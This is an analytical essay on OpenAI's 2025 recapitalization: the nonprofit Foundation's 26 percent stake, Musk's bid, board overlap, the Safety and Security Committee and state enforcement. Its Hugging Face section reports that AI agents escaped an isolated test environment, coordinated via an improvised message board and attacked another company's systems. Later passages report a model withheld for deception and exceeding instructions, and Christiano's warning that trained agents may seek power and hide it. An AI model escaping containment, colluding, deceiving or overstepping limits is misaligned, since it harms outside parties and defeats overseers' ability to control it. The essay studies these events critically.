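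Even so, a target like this seems the best of the proposals, and missing it by a year or two would matter less than not having one. Universities and research groups could hire people and plan projects if they knew that $3 billion was coming in 2027, and the public could see whether the Foundation was meeting its targets. The early targets would be better set in dollars, because 5 percent of an unlisted company's value could change by billions after a single funding round. By early December 2026, the Foundation had not published a spending target for the year after the pledge.

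## Was 26 percent a fair share for the nonprofit?

The spending targets all assume the Foundation's 26 percent stake, but some critics argue that the nonprofit should have received at least half of the company. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much money investors could have received under the old profit caps, a total OpenAI has never published. Trading the old arrangement for this stake looks good for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes moderately valuable, but bad if it becomes as valuable as its leaders hope.

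### What changed hands

Before October 2025, the nonprofit controlled the business and had two financial claims on it. The better-known claim was to all profit left after investors and employees reached their caps. The other was a capped stake, much like an investor's. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that the nonprofit received this stake in 2019 in return for assets it moved into the new subsidiary. They said the stake matched an independent valuation of those assets but did not give the figure.

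Neither claim could be counted on to bring in money soon, because OpenAI had warned its investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

The recapitalization replaced both claims with ordinary shares and the share rights. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent would have been 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The Decoder reported that Microsoft previously had a claim to roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft therefore exchanged a large share of the early profits for a smaller share of all profits.

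The remaining 47 percent went to employees and other investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

### A simplified comparison

Suppose the caps of all the investors and employees total C, and the company turns out to be worth V. The nonprofit's old claim pays nothing unless V is larger than C, in which case it pays V − C. The new shares are worth 0.26V either way. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. If the caps total $1 trillion, the old claim is worth more once the company is worth over about $1.35 trillion.

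The table compares the two using caps of $1 trillion and caps of $272 billion, an outside estimate from before OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

| Company's value | New 26 percent | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $228 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $728 billion | Nothing |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $1.08 trillion | $350 billion |
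| $2 trillion | $520 billion | $1.73 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion |

V has to mean what the business is eventually worth to its owners, which nobody knew in October 2025. The $500 billion price at the time was closer to an average over many possible futures, and this distinction greatly affects the value of the old claim.

For example, suppose the caps total $1 trillion and OpenAI has a one in five chance of ending up worth $2.5 trillion, but otherwise ends up worthless. Its average value is $500 billion. The new shares are worth $130 billion on average, while the old claim is worth $300 billion, because it pays $1.5 trillion in the good outcome. If OpenAI were instead certain to be worth $500 billion, the old claim would be worth nothing. People who think OpenAI has a small chance of making enormous profits should therefore think the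 nonprofit gave up a lot.

The comparison leaves out factors that favor each arrangement. The nonprofit's own capped stake in the old arrangement would have paid something even if the company never exceeded the caps. The share rights in the new arrangement could add to the nonprofit's holding, though probably only if the company's value rises above about $5 trillion. New investors would have reduced the nonprofit's portion under either arrangement. The formula also assigns no value to control or to getting money sooner, and it assumes that the company would be worth the same with or without caps, which OpenAI disputes.

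### How high were the caps?

The limit on returns of 100 times the investment applied only to the first investors. Microsoft's limit was much lower. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer showed a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested, GeekWire reported. According to a footnote, the $92 billion would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

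The $92 billion was probably the cap on Microsoft's return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes it as a target, but a fixed yearly increase looks more like a contract term.

If so, the cap would have stood at about $110 billion in late 2025. The shares Microsoft received in October were worth $135 billion, more than it could have collected under its old contract at that point. This supports the critics because it suggests that lifting the caps was valuable to investors immediately, not only if OpenAI made trillions.

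But the 20 percent annual increase also weakens the critics' case, because it made the old promise that the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps worth less than it sounded. Microsoft's cap would have been about $190 billion after four increases and about $1.4 trillion after 15, assuming the increases continued and Microsoft had not yet collected any of its return. If OpenAI grew by less than 20 percent a year, the cap would have grown faster than the company, leaving less and less for the nonprofit.

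The $272 billion estimate for all the caps combined comes from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine. Zvi Mowshowitz cites it in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He thinks it was too low even when Levine made it, and notes that OpenAI has raised more money since.

At the October price of $500 billion, Levine's estimate of $272 billion in caps would have left the nonprofit with $228 billion, or 46 percent of the company. For 26 percent to be exactly right, the caps would have had to total $370 billion, which is $98 billion more. If the investors in the $40 billion round led by SoftBank had a cap of two and a half times their money, their claims alone would add $100 billion, enough to close that gap. Nobody has published the terms that would show whether they had such a cap.

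Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, noticed that the nonprofit reported having no "controlled entities" on its tax return. She told Transformer, in *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, that this probably meant it had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. If she is right, it is harder to argue that the nonprofit was entitled to much more than 50 percent, at least on financial grounds.

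### What the critics think the nonprofit lost

Gary Mendoza, a former California official who oversaw the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross in the 1990s, argued that the nonprofit should get at least half of OpenAI. At the October price, half was worth $250 billion, or $120 billion more than the nonprofit received. In the simplified comparison, half would be the right share if the caps totaled $250 billion, so Mendoza's figure is close to the share Levine's estimate implies.

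The objection from Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI company watchdog the Midas Project, is more about the future. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the group argued that the public had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to". It pointed to OpenAI's 2019 claim that success would bring the nonprofit far more than it brought investors. On this view, the size of the Foundation's fortune today is irrelevant, because the nonprofit sold its claim on the returns from the outcome it existed to prepare for.

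Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and found a figure above $500 billion plausible. With Levine's caps, the comparison gives a loss of $250 billion if OpenAI is worth about $705 billion, and $500 billion if it is worth about $1.04 trillion. The estimates therefore depend on OpenAI becoming more valuable than it was in October 2025. Investors valued it at $852 billion the following spring, but by then it had raised a lot of new money, and under the old structure those new investors might also have been paid before the nonprofit.

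Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* has a good reply to Altman's argument that competition had made the caps less important. If investors refused to accept the caps, they must have seen some real chance of reaching them. Investors may also have disliked the caps because they were complicated, as OpenAI's lawyers said, but complexity alone would hardly justify the nonprofit giving up a valuable claim.

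### The Blue Cross precedent

Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to investors. The state did not at first make it set aside money for charity, because Blue Cross was still a nonprofit and controlled the business. Regulators and consumer groups then pressed for the public to be repaid, and in 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion by putting more than $3 billion into two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

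The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the foundations created in California's health conversions had boards separate from the companies that had produced their wealth. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the disputes over those conversions had established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders or executives. Robert Ross, who helped lead the conversion that created the California Endowment and then ran the foundation, later served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission.

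Nonprofits and labor leaders used the health conversions as a model in an April 2025 petition to California's attorney general. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit was not converting, and that the state law behind the health cases applied only to nonprofits that ran health facilities. OpenAI may be right about the scope of the law, but Blue Cross was also still a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit subsidiary when it first sold shares, and the public still had a claim on the value.

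We can't judge from the Blue Cross case whether 26 percent was the right number, however. Outside investors had bought only a small part of WellPoint, whereas OpenAI's investors had put in billions of dollars and had large contractual claims on the profits. The precedent supports the principle that a charity should get full value for whatever it gives up. It even more clearly supports having an independent board, which OpenAI's deal did not provide.

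### The case for the deal

OpenAI's best argument is that the nonprofit did not sell control. The plan reported in late 2024 would have given the nonprofit a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or 24 percent of a company valued at $157 billion, and taken away its control. A year later, the nonprofit received 26 percent and kept the power to appoint the directors, which was plainly better than the earlier plan.

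Experts disagreed about how much the nonprofit should be paid for losing control of OpenAI. Michael Labriola, a corporate lawyer, told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. Karen Blackistone, the general counsel of an investment firm, thought the law did not require a separate payment for control, while Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost. The final deal avoided most of this disagreement only if the nonprofit's control is as strong as it was before, and Mowshowitz thinks it is weaker.

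The new shares would also be worth something in far more scenarios than the old claim. If the caps totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI ended up worth $900 billion, the old claim to profit above the caps would be worth nothing, while 26 percent of the company would be worth $234 billion. A charity that wants to fund research in the next few years could reasonably prefer shares it can sell, even if it gives up some of the largest possible gains. It's less clear that the OpenAI Foundation should have made that trade, because its mission is about AGI, and the public may most need a large claim on OpenAI's profits if the company earns trillions from AGI.

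OpenAI's lawyers also wrote in their letter that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that OpenAI had raised money on the condition that the structure would soon change. Transformer reported that investors in the $6.6 billion round of late 2024 could have demanded their money back with 9 percent interest if OpenAI had not changed the structure within two years.

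This explains why new investors received uncapped shares, but not why old ones did. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could in principle have sold ordinary shares to newcomers and left Microsoft's cap alone. He also doubts that people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for a refund when their holdings had more than doubled in value. His argument about refunds is convincing, but OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for the reorganization. Microsoft gave that support as part of the agreement that removed its cap, so lifting the cap was probably part of what OpenAI gave in return.

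Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk" and that the return could just as easily have been zero. That is a good reason for Microsoft to collect the full return it originally negotiated. But that return already included a reward for risk, so his argument doesn't justify removing the limit on it after the investment succeeded.

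A smaller share can still be worth more if accepting it helps the company grow. In the simplified comparison, with caps of $272 billion and a company worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth $228 billion. For 26 percent to be worth that much, the company would have to be worth $877 billion, 75 percent more than $500 billion. OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation came close to this, but it included $122 billion of new money, and nobody can tell how much of the rest came from removing the caps and how much from better models and more customers.

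### How much weight does the $97 billion bid deserve?

In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets. The bidders included the investment firms 8VC, Vy Capital and Valor Equity Partners, and they gave OpenAI until 10 May to reply (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

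The bid mattered at the time because it was more than two and a half times the $37.5 billion stake reported a few months earlier. Fortune (2025) noted that after refusing it, OpenAI would find it hard to justify giving the nonprofit less than $97 billion. The board's duty was to the charity's purpose, not to shareholders, so it didn't have to take the highest price. But directors who declined such an offer still needed some reason to think the charity would be better off without it.

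In September, Taylor announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and in October it was worth a third more than the bid, so the nonprofit passed the test in dollars. The share of OpenAI that the bid represented depends on the valuation used. The bid was 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in late 2024, but only 32 percent of the $300 billion valuation in the SoftBank round.

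OpenAI's lawyers rejected Musk's bid as evidence, calling it a sham by a competitor and arguing that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Musk offered to withdraw the bid if the board stopped the planned conversion. That offer fits the suspicion that he cared more about stopping the conversion than about buying the assets. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman said Musk wanted to slow down a competitor.

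Because of these motives, the bid could be higher or lower than OpenAI's value to ordinary investors. A rival might pay more than that value to take over a competitor, or might name a price carelessly because it expected a refusal. But a first offer is often lower than the buyer's limit. The objection about control is more serious, because the bidders wanted to run OpenAI. Their price covered both control and future profits, so it can't show what the profits alone were worth.

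The trial did not settle the matter. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that the judge paused proceedings in April 2026 after Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document and unintentionally opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the bid. The jury later decided the case on the time limit for suing, not on what the nonprofit's assets were worth.

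### Did anyone check the price?

In a large corporate deal, a board often asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the price is financially fair to one side. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. No fairness opinion or detailed valuation is public.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. This is the best evidence that someone outside OpenAI examined the numbers. But the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement of her decision, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), contains no valuation and does not explain how anyone arrived at 26 percent. Her decision not to object to the deal does not mean she found that the nonprofit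 got the best available price.

California's agreement is even weaker evidence that the share was fair. The California Attorney General agreed not to object partly because OpenAI had represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. The agreement states that he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, though his office may have tested the figures privately.

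David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization without adequately evaluating what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer was a paid expert and based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. A defense lawyer asked whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission, given a stake worth $200 billion, and Schizer answered that it could have had more.

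Answering the lawyer's question wouldn't settle whether 26 percent was fair, because a charity that sells a $10 million building for $6 million has been underpaid even if $6 million covers all its plans.

Musk's damages expert calculated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained between $79 billion and $135 billion, and OpenAI hired Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford finance professor, to rebut the analysis. The trial could have tested these figures, but the verdict halted that phase, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the consulting firm that worked with Strebulaev. The expert's range also measures the two companies' alleged gains, not how many more shares the nonprofit should have received.

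In May 2026 Eyes on OpenAI asked California's attorney general to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI goes public (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). A stock market listing would give the Foundation's shares a public price, but it would not show what the nonprofit gave up for them. To work that out, an independent expert would need the old investment contracts, including each holder's cap and how quickly it rose, and the undisclosed terms of the share rights.

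## Can the Foundation hold the company to the mission?

OpenAI's best defense of the Foundation's 26 percent stake is that the Foundation also kept control of the company. On paper, it can replace the company's entire board, block a sale of the company and stop the release of a model. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves to replace it. The Safety and Security Committee is a more promising check. Its chair has testified that it delayed models, though very little about its work is public.

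The Foundation's powers come from three documents. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection the next day, with nearly the same conditions. The company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, makes some of those conditions part of the company's own rules.

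### Choosing the company's directors

The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give up those shares.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than some reports suggested. Both states use the word "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them. Not For Private Gain found the reason in the certificate, which also lets the other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board (three directors on a board of nine) in any twelve months.

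Such a vote would be hard to win. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation voted its original 26 percent against, the owners of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to agree. With the Foundation's stake diluted to 22.3 percent, the figure would still be about 86 percent. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Even so, a director who wanted to hold back a very profitable model would know that investors had a way to punish that decision.

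### A veto on major decisions

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new shares that carry a vote on directors, with some exceptions for one existing class
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out and harms the Class N shares

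These vetoes protect the company's structure but give the Foundation little control over the business. The Foundation could stop Microsoft from buying the company, for example, but it cannot veto the company's budget, research plans, lobbying or choice of chief executive. To change any of those, it would have to persuade or replace the company's directors. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit controlled the business at the management level.

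The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI, which bears directly on its mission. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that neither is still true. If OpenAI builds AGI, the Foundation will have the same powers over it as over any other product.

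OpenAI's Charter survived in a weaker form. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with another careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But California's memorandum requires the company only to publish the Charter, and the certificate does not include the promise to stop competing and assist, so that promise is hard to enforce.

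### When only the mission counts

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. The rule explicitly excludes shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against profit.

Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month, and the company's testers want two more months to find out why it sometimes deceives users. Waiting would cost the shareholders $1 billion. The directors can't consider that loss when they decide whether to wait, though they can consider the shareholders' financial interests when they set the model's price.

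This is the strongest protection in the agreements, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how far it reaches, because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain asked in September 2026 whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Lobbying against an AI safety law would probably fall outside the rule, although it could matter more for safety than many decisions about a single model.

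The mission also leaves room for commercial reasoning. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a model quickly is best for humanity because a delay would let a less careful competitor reach AGI first. The rule forbids directors from caring about revenue for the shareholders' sake, but it can hardly stop them from wanting it to advance the mission. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require written reasons at the time of each important decision, which would at least give a court a record to examine.

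### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee had much less power when it began in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee's present powers date from a board resolution of 15 September 2024. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models.

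The agreements with the states require the committee to remain part of the Foundation and bar the committee's chair from the company's board. The chair must receive the same information as the company's directors.

The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the company's actions in this area. The company writes its own risk thresholds, but the committee can demand safeguards or stop a release even if a model meets them.

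OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution, so the exact limits of the committee's power are unknown. The Foundation's board could narrow that power. It would have to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change, but the memorandum does not require his consent.

A committee of part-time directors also needs people to investigate for it. The company must provide the Foundation with staff and other help free of charge, which could include safety experts. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full time on overseeing the company. When Taylor was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. He may only have meant that the Foundation doesn't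 run a laboratory, but it is an odd answer from the chair of an organization whose committee is supposed to check the company's safety work.

### Who sits on the two boards?

The Foundation had eight directors in early 2026, and three more have joined since. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September. The Danish version of the OpenAI Foundation's news page, *Nyheder*, lists no later appointment, so the Foundation appears to have eleven directors. The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain, which compiled them before Christiano joined.

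| Foundation director | Role on the company's board | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in some of its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
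| David Vélez | Director | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Nonvoting observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Nonvoting observer | Not covered; led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

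Six of the company's nine directors have some commercial tie, though only Altman is an employee. The memorandum requires a majority of the directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whose outside interests are a problem.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A data-center fund needs AI companies to keep growing fast, while a bank that pays for OpenAI's models doesn't get richer when OpenAI's share price rises and has its own reasons to want a safe product.

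### The trouble with shared directors

Catherine Bracy, Judith Bell and Orson Aguilar, all from California nonprofits, inferred that the Foundation could not act independently of the company because their boards overlap. OpenAI replied that it had conflict-of-interest policies and that the two boards met separately. OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards partly "to avoid fragmented governance".

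That is an advantage for a company whose chief executive was once suddenly fired. Directors who attend the company's meetings also know much more about it than outsiders would.

The reply about conflicts is weaker. Under an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy, a director with a conflict leaves the room and the others decide. If the Foundation's board had to decide whether to dismiss the company's directors, nine people would have to leave, and Kolter and Christiano would decide alone. Separate meetings don't help much either, since the nine would already know why they had made the decision they were now supposed to judge. The memorandum also requires them to take yearly training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer helps teach.

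OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked in October 2025 about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman.

Obsolete reported that two former OpenAI employees disagreed about how much the overlap matters. Page Hedley, who helped organize the Not For Private Gain campaign, thought it badly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Todor Markov thought the damage was partly offset because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

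Hedley's group went further, arguing that if most of the directors put the company first, the Class N shares would mainly protect those directors from big investors such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off Musk's takeover bid. The shares can protect a charity's mission or a management team's jobs, depending on who controls the Foundation.

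### A Danish foundation with its own board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a large company while owning a minority of its shares, but most of the foundation's directors don't sit on the company's board. In late 2025, the foundation's board disagreed with Novo Nordisk's leaders about how much to change the company's board. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation had enough votes to elect the replacements it wanted.

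The comparison is less clear than it used to be because one of those people, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, has also become chair of the company. The dispute was also about business performance after the share price fell, so the foundation was not giving up profit for the public's benefit. Still, people who had no seats on the company's board to lose could judge the company from outside. The OpenAI Foundation has only two such directors.

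### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board tried to do so in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but the attempt failed within days.

Kolter gave better evidence when he testified in May 2026. He told the court that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay "two times", and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted.

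This counts against Weissman's claim, but it is hard to say how much. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The committee had existed since 2024, so some or all of the delays may have happened before the recapitalization. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

### The Hugging Face attack

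The hardest test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and news coverage, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

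OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the testing three days later. OpenAI did not realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

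The committee is best known for its power to block releases, but that power could not have prevented the damage, which the models did before OpenAI released them. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring during the tests, but only if it knew about the earlier failures. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. It did say that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

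*Not For Private Gain* concluded that OpenAI might have broken the mission-only rule. The attack alone doesn't prove this, because engineers can underestimate a danger without anyone weighing it against profit, and models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests. But the attack does suggest that the Foundation can't rely on the company to notice and report every problem, which strengthens the case for giving the committee its own staff.

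The group reviewed 20 commitments in the agreements. It found clear evidence that OpenAI was keeping five and listed three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the independent majority on the company's board. For eight others, it could only presume that OpenAI was complying, because no public evidence showed whether it was. The group's doubts are unsurprising given its campaign, but the shortage of public information is real.

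OpenAI released a model called Astra in early September, weeks after the attack. It had classed the model's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. At the start of September, the framework still did not specify safeguards for that level. OpenAI had promised to update the framework, and had paused part of Astra's training and testing while it improved security.

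According to a TechCrunch report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee presumably approved Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

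On 9 September Paul Christiano said he was joining the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He was also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI.

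In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He called these numbers rough statements of his own beliefs, not the output of a model.

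He argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones, and he thought that within six months this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade. He also argued that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

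Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that slowing development was one of the steps AI companies could take. A committee member who says this publicly on the day he joins is unlikely to approve the company's decisions without question.

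OpenAI promised that within a year a second Foundation director would not sit on the company's board. Under Delaware's wording, Christiano's appointment keeps that promise about seven weeks early. But California's memorandum says that at least one "current" director besides the chair will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and OpenAI should have taken one of the others off the company's board.

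That would be a technical breach at most. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and the Foundation found one. This probably does more for oversight than taking a seat away from an existing director. But Christiano has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board and none on the company's. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard the committee he joined still has a lot to publish.

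### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Christiano's statement, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, and that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

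Public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI but do not establish which person or group inside the company made it, or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI. But he was objecting that a private company, rather than a public authority, gets to decide such things, so his use of "unilateral" is not evidence about the committee's role.

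The company's safety staff may have seen the test results and withdrawn the model before the committee had to vote on it. Or the committee may have asked questions or threatened to refuse, and let the company announce the withdrawal. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for information had delayed models before. There is no evidence that Christiano had anything to do with the withdrawal, despite the suggestive timing.

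If the company acted alone, the episode reflects well on its safety team but offers little evidence about the Foundation. A check can also work by making people more careful before anyone uses it, though that would be very hard for outsiders to see. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the committee's decision on each major model, even in a sentence or two.

### Who can enforce the terms?

If the Foundation's board does not enforce the terms, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

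Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorneys general can also act on any breach of the specific terms, such as the promise to report at least once a year on the company's progress toward the mission. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026.

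The states also have some ways to monitor the Foundation and the company. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The 21 days' notice that the Foundation owes the attorney general also covers any change to the company's mission. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review what it reports, but he has no veto and would have to persuade a court if he objected.

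This arrangement suits slow decisions such as a merger much better than a model the company plans to release next week, because the attorney general may not hear about the danger in time and a lawsuit could take months. Both offices also have less leverage than they had in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. That September they sent the board a harsh letter about deaths linked to ChatGPT, and the day before they cleared the restructuring, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental health crises.

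Private enforcement looks even less likely. Musk's lawsuit has failed. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its purpose, but most of OpenAI's shareholders would lose money if the company became more cautious. The Foundation is the one large shareholder with a duty to the mission, but the same board that oversees the company would have to decide whether to sue.

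## Does giving money away fulfil the mission?

Better oversight would not settle whether making grants is what OpenAI's founders meant their nonprofit to do. When the Foundation announced the pledge, Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor who had warned against relying on OpenAI's tax forms, told Beaty that people tend to ask whether OpenAI is using the wealth it creates for a charitable purpose. He thought it equally important to ask whether the product is "serving humanity as they envisioned".

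The pledge can do well by the first standard but has little bearing on the second. Giving a billion dollars to medical research, jobs and community groups is charitable. But except for whatever part funds research on model safety, the money doesn't make ChatGPT safer for teenagers or a future model less likely to break out of a test.

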